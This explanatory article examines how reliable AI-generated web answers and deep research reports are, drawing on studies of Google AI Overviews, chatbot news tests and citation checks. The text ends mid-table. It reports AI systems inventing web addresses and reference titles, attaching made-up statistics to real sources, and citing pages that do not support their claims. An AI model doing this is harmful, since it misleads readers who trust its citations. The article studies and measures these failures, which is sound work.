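# How reliable are reports that AI compiles from the web, and how should readers check them?

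## What is a web-extraction report, and what counts as an error in one?

A web-extraction report is an answer, report or table whose facts an artificial intelligence (AI) system has collected from web pages. The system pairs a search engine with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text. The reader gets prose or a filled-in table, usually with citations to web pages, instead of a list of links.

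Most people encounter this kind of report as the short answer that a search engine shows above its ordinary results. Google's AI Overviews have more than two billion users. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) warn in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that many of these users may not realize a machine wrote what they are reading. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) asked Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 for *Does the Citation Matter?*. The overviews averaged 283 words, and those with any citations had eight or nine sources.

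Deep research agents are AI systems that run many searches on their own and then write a long report with citations. According to OpenAI, a user of the ChatGPT version describes the outcome they want, reviews a proposed research plan, can interrupt the run to change its focus, and receives a structured report with source links.

Another type of report is a table of facts. The user supplies a question and column headings, and the system has to find every row that belongs and fill every cell. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made up of 200 such requests. In one, the user asks for the minimum grade point average (GPA) for admission to master's programs in civil engineering at the eight Ivy League universities in the United States and at Australia's Group of Eight. A complete answer has 16 rows and four columns: country, university,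 alliance and minimum GPA.

### How a system compiles one

*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, divides the work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report. A system takes roughly eight steps within those stages, and something different can go wrong at each step.

The AI begins by splitting the question into searches, which Google calls "query fan-out" in its version. For a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds, the model may also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. If the plan for the university table covers only American admission rules, the searches will miss half the rows. The AI then runs the searches. Wong and colleagues saw agents give up after one failed attempt and answer from whatever they had, or from the model's own memory, when new keywords might have found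 the page.

The system then has to fetch the pages, and some will not open. When Agnoli and colleagues tried to download the pages Google had cited, some sites blocked automated access, and social media threads were inaccessible. An agent that can't open a page has to do without it, even if it is a good source.

Once a page opens, software must extract plain text from its code, which also contains menus and styling. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three common tools for doing this. The study was about preparing training data for language models, but the conversion problem is the same. Of these tools, jusText generally dropped tables altogether, resiliparse sometimes ran columns together, and trafilatura could lose the contents of cells. A GPA requirement in a table on an admissions page could vanish at this point, and the model would have no sign that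 it had been there.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes three open-source deep research systems. In each, a "searcher" picks out facts from web pages as snippets or summaries, a "researcher" merges these into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. Separate runs of a language model perform these roles. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to the telephone game, in which a whispered message changes as people pass it on.

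Picking out a fact can make it misleading even when the system copies the words exactly, because the sentence that qualified them is left out. Merging hides where a fact came from. In one case, a searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator passed it along unchanged because it looked like any other note. At the writing step, the orchestrator of TrajectoryKit, a system with a small model, repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to real sources. At the last step, attaching citations, another system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited the ID numbers of its own internal notes, which no reader can open. Some steps contribute more to the errors in the finished report than others.

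It is uncertain whether every product follows this order. Google describes its system as retrieving pages first and generating the response from them. But Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews with no citations scored about as well against physicians' marking schemes as overviews with them (40.4% against 39.2%). They suggest that the model may write first and look for matching pages afterward, or that it may rely mostly on what it learned in training, but they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. Under either explanation, a link beside a sentence is weak evidence that the sentence came from the linked page.

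### Accurate, supported and missing

It therefore helps to judge a claim on both accuracy and support. A claim is *accurate* if it is true, and *supported* if the cited page states or clearly implies it. A claim can be both, neither, or only one of the two.

| | The cited page supports the claim | The cited page does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | The Bob Marley Museum opened in 1986, with a link to the newspaper report of the opening | The Bob Marley Museum opened in 1986, with a link to a Facebook post of visitors' photographs and no opening date |
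| **Inaccurate** | The journalist Thomas Germain won a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, as a blog post relates; Germain had invented the event | The Classical Music Hall of Fame has no record of inducting Yo-Yo Ma, with a link to the hall's own site, which lists Ma |

The lower two examples are real Google answers, reported in a New York Times article that the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Germain planted the blog post as a test, and Google repeated its claim a day later. Opening the post would not have helped a reader catch the error, because the claim was on the page, but opening the source in the Yo-Yo Ma case would have exposed the mistake.

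The upper two are variations on a third real case, in which Google gave the wrong year, 1987, for the museum. It linked to the Facebook post, a travel blog with an inexact date, and a Wikipedia article that contained both 1986 and 1987. Because the Wikipedia article supports the wrong year in one place and contradicts it in another, it shows that a claim can't always be classed as simply supported or unsupported.

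A true claim is still a problem when the cited page does not contain it, because a reader who opens the link cannot tell it from an invented one. One of the health answers that Agnoli and colleagues examined told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction, so the parent could not use the links to check whether it was good advice. Across the health answers, the share of supported statements had almost no correlation with the accuracy score (0.01), though both were graded automatically and are therefore noisy.

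An *omission* is a fact or entry that belongs in the report but is missing. Readers can't find omissions by checking the claims in the report; they need an independent count or a second list. For example, another WideSearch task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, and the full answer has 533 rows. A reader could check every row of a 500-row version, find them all correct, and not learn that 33 concerts were missing. In prose reports, omissions can matter more than misstatements. Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question, and 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for missing content, while 11% were for incorrect statements.

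"Omission" has a second meaning in this literature. Xu and colleagues split overviews into 98,020 atomic claims, single statements of fact that can each be checked separately, and call omission the most common failure among them. They mean that the cited page does not mention the claim, which happened with 7.0% of claims. The cited page conflicted with a further 4.1%. Both are failures of support as defined above.

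*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three reader responses that studies often conflate. *Skepticism* is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking. *Verification* is checking it against another source, which a person can try and fail to do. *Reliance* is letting the answer affect what one decides or does, and *appropriate reliance* means accepting correct answers and rejecting incorrect ones. None of these guarantees the next. Someone might doubt the 1987 date, open the Wikipedia article, find both years, give up and write down 1987 anyway. That reader was skeptical and tried to verify the date, but failed and relied on it regardless. *Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A reader who feels 90% sure of each of ten answers but is right about only six is badly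 calibrated.

### Precision, recall and what "accuracy" measures

Researchers score a table by comparing it with a reference answer that people have compiled. *Precision* is the share of the system's entries that are correct. *Recall* is the share of entries in the reference answer that the system listed correctly. Omissions lower recall but don't affect precision.

Suppose a system lists 12 of the 16 universities in the table and gets the GPA wrong for three of them but everything else right. Under row-by-row scoring, a row is correct only if every cell in it is correct, so 9 of the 12 rows are correct and precision is 75%. The reference table has 16 rows, so recall is 9 out of 16, or 56%.

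*F1* combines the two in a single number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For these rows, F1 is 64%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a system can't score well by returning only a few correct rows. A table with only one row, if that row were correct, would have 100% precision and 6% recall. The ordinary average of those is 53%, but F1 is 12%.

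The choice of unit changes the result just as much. The same table looks far better when one counts cells.

| Unit | Right | Listed | Expected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell (item) | 45 | 48 | 64 | 94% | 70% | 80% |
| Row | 9 | 12 | 16 | 75% | 56% | 64% |

Wong and colleagues count a table as a success only if it matches the reference completely, so a single error makes the whole table fail. Real systems also score lower by row than by cell. On WideSearch, the system in *SearchOS-V1* (2026) reached 83.9% precision by cell and 59.0% by row, while its recall was 79.7% by cell and 55.8% by row.

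*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two citation measures for early AI search engines. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claim. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that their citations support, individually or together. Citations support a claim if an ordinary listener would accept it with the words "According to cited webpages" in front of it.

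Suppose an answer about cycling has three sentences. The first says cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and it links to one page for each benefit. The second links to a page that doesn't support it, and the third has no link. Only the first sentence is fully supported, so citation recall is one in three. Its two links count as correct because together they support the whole sentence, so citation precision is two in three. A system that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have very high citation recall but very low citation precision.

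Despite its name, citation recall does not detect omissions. It checks only whether the sentences in an answer have supporting links, so an answer can score perfectly and still leave out half of what the reader needed. Neither citation measure tests whether claims are true, so an answer that repeated the hot-dog championship claim would pass both.

These definitions vary between papers. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) has human graders count a citation as good if it supports at least part of a claim, provided the claim has full support. If one link supports a whole claim and a second supports half of it, citation precision is 100% under that rule but 50% under Liu and colleagues' rule, because the second link adds nothing. Liu and colleagues also require a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", whereas Hirsch and colleagues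 first discard sentences that need no citation.

An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted. Oumi, an AI startup, tested AI Overviews for the New York Times in early 2026 and found that about 91% of the overviews contained the correct answer, 67% of individual claims had support in the cited sources, and 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. The 91% figure covers only the answer to the question asked, so an overview that gets a date right but adds two false details still counts as correct.

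The health audit by Agnoli and colleagues has a similar spread. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy, but of those the researchers graded on a general test for factually incorrect information, 93.4% passed. Most of the gap comes from omissions, which lose accuracy points but do not make an answer false. The general test was also lenient. Where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made one.

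Studies also disagree about what share of claims in AI Overviews are supported. In 2026 Xu and colleagues found that about 89% were, Oumi found 67%, and Agnoli and colleagues found 47%. Google's system may have changed between the tests, but the methods differ enough to account for much of the gap. Xu and colleagues used trending searches and a language model as the judge. Agnoli and colleagues used long health questions and a classifier that was stricter than people; correcting for that strictness raises their figure to an estimated 57%. Their 47% also leaves out 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. Counting those as unsupported, as citation recall does, lowers the uncorrected figure to 33%.

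## How accurate are short AI answers drawn from web pages?

In two of the largest tests of 2026, Google's AI Overviews answered about 90% of factual questions correctly, and the cited pages supported about 90% of claims. However, many of the correct answers came with links that did not fully support them. Other chatbots' scores have ranged from near perfect to very poor, depending on what the researchers asked and what they counted as an error.

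### How often the cited pages back an overview

Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis studied how well sources support Google's AI overviews. From March 13 to April 21, 2026, they ran 55,393 searches that were trending on Google in the United States, each in a browser with no history. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them (13.7%). It showed one for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of other searches. About half of all the searches were about sports.

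A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split each overview into an average of about 13 atomic claims. It compared each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | A claim from the study | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
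| Vague | The cited pages support the claim only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (one page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony) | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with one another | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page has 2023, another 2024) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page describes a loop around it, without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
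| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | 7.0% |

Clear and vague claims both count as supported, and together they make up 89.0% of the total. The other 11.0% are unsupported. Nobody checked whether the cited pages were accurate, so even a claim marked "incorrect" may be true.

The cited pages supported every claim in 41.9% of overviews and 93% of the claims in the median overview. They supported fewer than half the claims in 2.7% of overviews, and none of the claims in 64 overviews. If every overview had 13 claims and each claim independently had an 11% chance of being unsupported, only about 22% of overviews would have every claim supported. The actual share is almost twice that. Some of the difference comes from short overviews, which have fewer claims that could be unsupported, but it also suggests that unsupported claims are concentrated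 in some overviews.

Two people checked the model's work. They found only 24 faulty claims among the 1,379 from 100 overviews, but the model had missed another 273 facts, so about one fact in six was never tested. The checkers then labeled 100 of the model's verdicts themselves, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. In the other two, one "clear" and one "vague", the model had rated the support too highly. Twenty verdicts is a small sample for the "clear" label, which covers 82,933 claims. If one "clear" claim in twenty were unsupported, the unsupported share would be about 15% instead of 11%, although the misjudged "clear" claim may only have deserved a "vague".

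The 11% could also be too high because the researchers did not download pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar platforms, which accounted for 14.2% of the links. Of the claims labeled incorrect or omitted, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one of these pages. If the unread pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

That floor is probably too low. Roughly 1,400 of the 5,658 claims contradicted a page the researchers read. They define a claim that one page supports and another contradicts as "ambiguous", which still counts as unsupported. Reclassifying only the omitted claims as supported raises the floor to about 6.7%.

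Live information caused a different kind of false alarm. Google takes temperatures and forecasts from a weather feed. The researchers often downloaded the cited weather page hours or days after the overview appeared, when the numbers had changed. School districts also update their lists of closings by the minute in bad weather. In these cases the overview was probably right when Google showed it, but the study marked it as unsupported.

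The study's design favors Google in one way, because the model could find its evidence on any of the cited pages, and the median overview had eight links. Someone who opens only one or two of them will find less support than the study did.

### Differences between topics

Climate had by far the lowest score, with 48.2% of claims supported, but weather searches dominate that category, so the figure is weak evidence of accuracy on climate questions. Jobs and education scored 76.9% with searches about school closings and 87.7% without them. The table gives the strongest and weakest of the other categories. For the last three rows, Xu and colleagues removed searches for live information.

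| Topic | Overviews collected | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 74 | 94.8% |
| Politics | 162 | 93.7% |
| Science | 622 | 91.8% |
| Business and finance | 880 | 91.4% |
| Hobbies and leisure | 546 | 91.4% |
| Technology | 86 | 89.4% |
| Jobs and education | 43 | 87.7% |
| Shopping | 23 | 85.9% |

Xu and colleagues think the ranking reflects how much authoritative, edited text exists on each topic, and that Google may also hold health and other high-stakes subjects to a stricter standard. Both ideas are plausible, but each of the bottom rows is based on a few dozen overviews, so one bad answer could noticeably change the shopping figure.

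Xu and colleagues' health result of 94.8% needs particular care, because Agnoli and colleagues found support for only 47% of statements in Google's health answers. The two studies used different searches and judges, and Xu and colleagues also told their model to discard advice and instructions to the reader before checking began. An instruction to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, for example, would not have been counted. The 94.8% therefore applies only to the factual statements in health answers, although much of what people want from those answers is advice.

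Source quality had almost no relationship to how well claims were supported. The correlation was about 0.045, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The study measured source quality with an existing credibility score for websites, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines ratings by experts and the public. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sites that Google cited averaged 0.732, compared with 0.645 for the ordinary results on the same page.

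This makes sense if most failures happen when the model adds something that the page does not contain, since a claim can be missing from a Reuters article as easily as from a blog. The score is limited because it covers whole websites rather than single pages, and about 40% of the links led to sites without a rating. Still, links to respected sites are poor evidence that the linked pages support the overview's claims.

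### Why accuracy rose while support fell

The New York Times article on AI Overviews reports an analysis by Oumi, which put 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions, to Google in October 2025. Oumi repeated the test in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 as the model behind the overviews. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

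Those percentages have different bases, so it helps to convert them into shares of all answers.

| | October 2025, Gemini 2 | February 2026, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the links fully support it | 54% | 40% |
| Correct, but the links do not fully support it | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

(Oumi gives 39% for the top right cell, presumably because it used unrounded numbers.) Google's answers became more accurate, but a reader was less likely to be able to confirm one through its links.

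The newly correct answers, which amount to six in every hundred, can't account for all of this increase. Even if none of them had full support, the unsupported share of correct answers would have risen only from 37% to about 41%. The rest of the increase must come from questions that Google was already answering correctly with good links.

Accuracy and support can diverge because the accuracy score covers only the requested fact, while full support requires links that back everything in the overview. A stronger model may retain more from its training and give the right year even when none of the linked pages contains it. In Google's own test of Gemini 3 without search, 28% of its output was incorrect, so it could get most things right from its training alone. A newer model may also write longer answers, which contain more details for the links to support. Or Google may have changed how it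 picks links. Oumi's figures are consistent with all of these explanations.

Google objected that SimpleQA itself contains wrong answers. It probably does, but those errors would mostly lower Google's accuracy score, because a correct overview would be marked wrong if it didn't match a faulty answer key. They can't explain the rise from 85% to 91%, since Oumi asked the same number of questions from the same benchmark both times. They also have little effect on the finding about links. Even if all of the 9% of answers marked wrong were right and fully supported, 51% of all answers would still be correct but not fully supported.

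Google's other objection was that the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google." This is harder to dismiss, because few people ask questions like when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Xu and colleagues used popular searches and found 11% of claims unsupported, against 33% in Oumi's test. The results for whole answers were much closer. In the Xu study, 58% of the overviews for trending searches contained at least one unsupported claim, and 56% of Oumi's correct answers lacked full support. Some of that agreement may be luck, because the studies used different judges and definitions. Claims are probably better supported for ordinary searches than for obscure trivia, but an overview with a dozen claims still has a good chance of containing one that its links don't support.

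The objection applies even more to the article's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The estimate multiplies the 9% error rate by more than five trillion searches a year, which assumes that every search produces an overview and that every question is as hard as SimpleQA's. If only 13.7% of searches produce an overview, as Xu and colleagues found, the total falls to about seven million an hour. This is still a rough guess, because the 13.7% comes from trending searches, which are not typical of all searches.

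Oumi also graded the answers with its own AI system, which can make mistakes. Nobody has published a human check of that system's grading as detailed as the one Xu and colleagues did of their own grading.

### Answers that change from one day to the next

Google may write a new overview each time someone searches. According to the New York Times article, the same search can produce a correct answer and then an incorrect one seconds later.

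Most studies test each question only once, so they can't show whether a score of 91% means that Google always fails on the same 9% of questions or that it fails on any question about one time in eleven. Asking again would expose an error only in the second case. Testing each question once matters less for Oumi's overall score, because with 4,326 questions this kind of chance variation would shift it by only about a percentage point.

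Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests leading AI models by asking them the same questions every day, according to its *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. It judges them on factuality, consistency, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. A model is consistent if it gives materially the same answer over time and when someone words the question differently.

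The first results appeared in October 2026 in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. They cover ten weeks of daily testing with a set of 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Human fact-checkers graded the answers. Many were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the sensitive questions.

Some chatbots gave outdated policies or figures as if they were current. Several gave a rule that applies in one of the United Kingdom's four nations as if it applied in all of them. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and in one of these a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The benchmark has only 22 questions, so it is better evidence of what kinds of error happen than of how common they are across everything people ask.

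Other evidence suggests that AI answers can be much less stable on some tasks. SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT Was Asked the Same Question 10 Times. The Answers Kept Changing* describes an experiment in which researchers used identical prompts to ask ChatGPT ten times whether each of a set of statements was true or false. It was consistent for only about 73% of the statements, and it called several true five times and false five times. Labeling a statement is a different task from looking up a fact on the web, so this rate may not apply to search answers.

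The wording of a search can also change the answer. Researchers at Australia's ADM+S Centre collected Google results for a week in January 2026 and found that searches with conspiratorial wording brought up notably different AI overviews. For instance, "15 minute city segregation" refers to the same planning idea as "15-minute cities", but it hints at what the searcher believes. The effect was strongest for lesser-known theories.

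### Tests on news and voting

Two widely quoted studies from 2025 reported much higher error rates. Both tested older systems and measured somewhat different things than Oumi or Xu and colleagues did.

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Researchers gave each tool excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for 1,600 queries in all, and chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. Perplexity did best but was still wrong 37% of the time, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*.

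The task was difficult and unusual. A tool had to identify one exact page, and a copy of the article on another site did not count. Some of the publishers also blocked AI companies' web crawlers. The tools seldom declined to answer when they couldn't find the article, and some invented links. The result is good evidence of how those tools handled sources in early 2025, but it does not mean that they got 37% or more of ordinary facts wrong.

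In a broader study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and graded the answers. Of more than 3,000 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). 31% had a problem with sourcing, 20% with factual accuracy and 14% with missing context, and some answers had more than one. The 20% is the figure to compare with other measures of accuracy, because the 45% also counts answers that were true but badly sourced or short of context.

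Newer systems have done better on news when the questions are narrow. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions in February 2026. The questions came from BBC stories published the same day, in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. The older and smaller GPT-4o mini got 69.0%.

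Those scores somewhat overstate the chatbots' accuracy. Each question offered five options, and when the researchers removed them in a smaller test, scores fell by 11–13% for the best systems and 16–17% for the group as a whole. BBC pages are also easy for search tools to find. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, which may have helped it, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is more accurate. On Hindi questions, the chatbots averaged 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages, and cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

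How a person asks a question can affect accuracy more than which chatbot they use. Suzgun and colleagues added a subtle false detail to their questions, of the kind someone might include after misremembering a story. Models that had scored 88–96% on questions without false details then scored between 19% and 70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

Longer answers to open questions do worse still. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* found at least one false claim in 25% of Gemini's news answers, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. The company's researchers asked more than 3,100 questions, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections had a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). An answer with nine true claims and one false one counts as a failure, so these rates are higher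 than the share of claims that are false. Claude had the best average score for source quality despite its 41% rate, which fits the finding by Xu and colleagues that good sources do not guarantee faithful claims.

AI summaries in search results may also be less reliable than chatbots that search the web. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested both on false stories that foreign governments had spread. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly rejected the stories, and that the search summaries did so less often but still in most cases.

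The most recent results concern voting. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions. In follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026, the error rate for both had dropped to zero, CyberScoop reports. But counting only false statements misses omissions. ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, and fewer than 40% of answers linked to the state's election website.

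In October 2026, a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Among the seven systems studied, which included AI Overviews, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes NPR's reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

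The studies used different systems, questions and months, so both results could be right. A zero for two products in three states can't be generalized to seven products and a wider set of questions, and deadlines change often enough that a system relying on an old page can give the wrong date. The October results are among the newest available for short answers, but they are reported by product rather than model version. They therefore can't be used to determine how much the models released in autumn 2026 have improved on those tested by Oumi and by Xu and colleagues between October 2025 and April 2026.

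## How well do the citations in long research reports hold up?

Most links in deep research agents' reports open and lead to a page on the right topic, but the page is much less likely to contain the claim. In a May 2026 comparison of 14 models, more than 94% of the leading models' links worked, but an AI judge found support on the cited page for only 39–77% of their claims, depending on the model. The method probably understates support somewhat.

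### Does the page exist?

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links in ten systems' answers to questions from the same set of 100 research tasks. Two of the systems were deep research agents and eight were chat models with a search tool. The researchers' software requested each address as a browser would. If the site returned an error or did not respond, the software looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. If there was a saved copy from any date, the researchers counted the page as one that had since gone. If there was no copy, they counted the address as invented.

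Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links did not open, and 3% to 13% apparently never existed. The table shows six of the ten systems.

| System | Links checked | Did not open | Apparently invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
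| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Google's agent averaged 113 links per report, so a typical report had about 21 that did not open, including 15 that were invented. OpenAI's agent averaged 41 links per report, of which about four did not open, including one or two that were invented.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than chat models with search do (10.7% against 4.8%). But almost three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, so the 10.7% mostly reflects one product. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the chat models' average. The researchers suggest that an agent can combine parts of several real addresses into a plausible new one, and that OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has visited. They could not check this because they had no access to the inner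 workings of either product.

A real page that disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved it looks the same as an invented one, which raises the share counted as invented. Rao and colleagues still call their figures lower bounds, partly because they excluded addresses where the site refused automated visitors. But that exclusion left out few bad links. When they later opened a sample of uncertain addresses in a real browser, 99.7% of the refused ones belonged to working sites. About half of the addresses that had failed to connect also belonged to working sites, though the main test had counted failed connections as links that did not open. The true rates could therefore be lower than the published ones.

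Still, gaps in the archive can't explain every missing copy. Four of the OpenAI chat models produced roughly 110 links that did not open, and the archive had no copy of any of them. It should have had some if those were real pages that later vanished. For OpenAI's deep research agent, the archive had copies of about 65% of the pages that did not open, as we would expect if the agent really searched the web but sometimes used an outdated index.

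Rao and colleagues compared fields by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 questions written by experts in 32 of them. Of the 168,021 links in the answers, 8.2% did not open. The rate was lowest in business (5.4%) and highest in theology (11.4%), though the theology figure is uncertain by about three points either way. Healthcare and medicine had the third highest rate, at 10.8%. Clinical guidance changes often and health organizations rearrange their websites, so some of these pages had probably moved. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the same medical questions 17.4% of Claude's links did not open, compared with 7.1% of GPT-5.1's and 5.3% of Gemini's.

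These field rates don't directly measure how often models invent addresses, because they include pages that used to exist. The researchers also took the addresses from the models' search records, which may list pages that the finished answer never cited.

They then built urlhealth, a small program that a model can call to check its links before it answers. The program labels each link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown, and the model can replace the bad ones and check again. On 435 of the expert questions, the share of links that did not work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

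Those final figures leave out the addresses that urlhealth labeled unknown, which were 10–20% of the total. In the browser check, 11% of such addresses were dead. If the same share applies here, the real failure rates are one or two percentage points higher, but the improvement is still large. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, benefited much less. It called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, in one case for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links did not work.

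A link checker doesn't check whether a page supports the claim that cites it. If a model replaces an invented address with a real page that doesn't support the claim, the citation passes the check and the mistake becomes harder to spot.

### References with invented titles

A citation in a formal report also gives authors, a title and a date, and a system can get these wrong even when the source is real. Rao and colleagues did not measure these errors. Most of the evidence comes from medicine. *Deep Research Agents*, a 2026 opinion article by Wong, Ong and colleagues in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, reviews other researchers' tests in that field.

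In one of those tests, Keplinger and colleagues asked five deep research agents to write a literature review on dermatology. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's agent led to an identifiable publication, and about 70% were correct in every detail. Roughly half the references from the Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity agents had invented authors or titles. Even for OpenAI's agent, more than half the cited statements misrepresented the source in some way, for instance by misreading a result or adding a detail not in the paper.

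Wong, Ong and colleagues got a better result when they asked OpenAI's agent for a table of recent findings on which cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. The agent finished in under eight minutes, and they found no errors when they checked every statement and reference against the original papers. They present this as one successful run and warn against expecting the same on other tasks. One literature review and one table are too few to establish an error rate for medicine, but they show that the same product can produce both an error-free report and a badly flawed one.

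Some large firms have published reports with invented references. In June 2026 the AI-detection company GPTZero published an examination of *Total Experience*, a report on AI agents that the consulting firm KPMG issued in October 2025. According to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, GPTZero judged 40 of the 45 citation titles fake and found that only five citations pointed accurately to real sources. A citation with a fake title can still refer to a real source, and The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* describes most of the citations as loose paraphrases.

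The claims in the text were wrong too. KPMG had described uses of AI at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. All four disputed the descriptions, and the Financial Times confirmed the errors. GPTZero's "best guess", quoted in Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI*, is that someone asked an AI research tool for case studies and copied the results without checking them. KPMG said it expects its staff to validate content and verify sources.

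A similar case emerged at PwC Middle East the next month. OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) describes four reports, published between 2024 and 2026, with fake footnotes and claims that nobody could verify. Reports like these attract attention because they are bad, so they can't show how common the problem is. But people and AI systems treat consulting reports as credible and may repeat their false claims, a risk that GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, calls "secondary hallucinations". A later AI report could cite the KPMG study for a false claim, and the citation would pass any check of whether the source supports the claim.

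### Does the page support the claim?

The most detailed recent comparison of models on this question is *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the American arm of PwC. They gave 14 models research questions from a pool of 130. Each model worked inside the same basic research agent, which searched the web and wrote a report with links. The research modes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell have their own search tools and instructions, so they may score differently.

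Software split each report into sentences, paired every sentence with its links and downloaded the linked pages. It then ran three tests on each pair. The first checked whether the page opened. In the second, an AI judge read up to 5,000 characters of the page, or about 800 words, and decided whether it was on the same topic as the sentence. In the third, the judge compared the sentence's facts, numbers and dates with the page.

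| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
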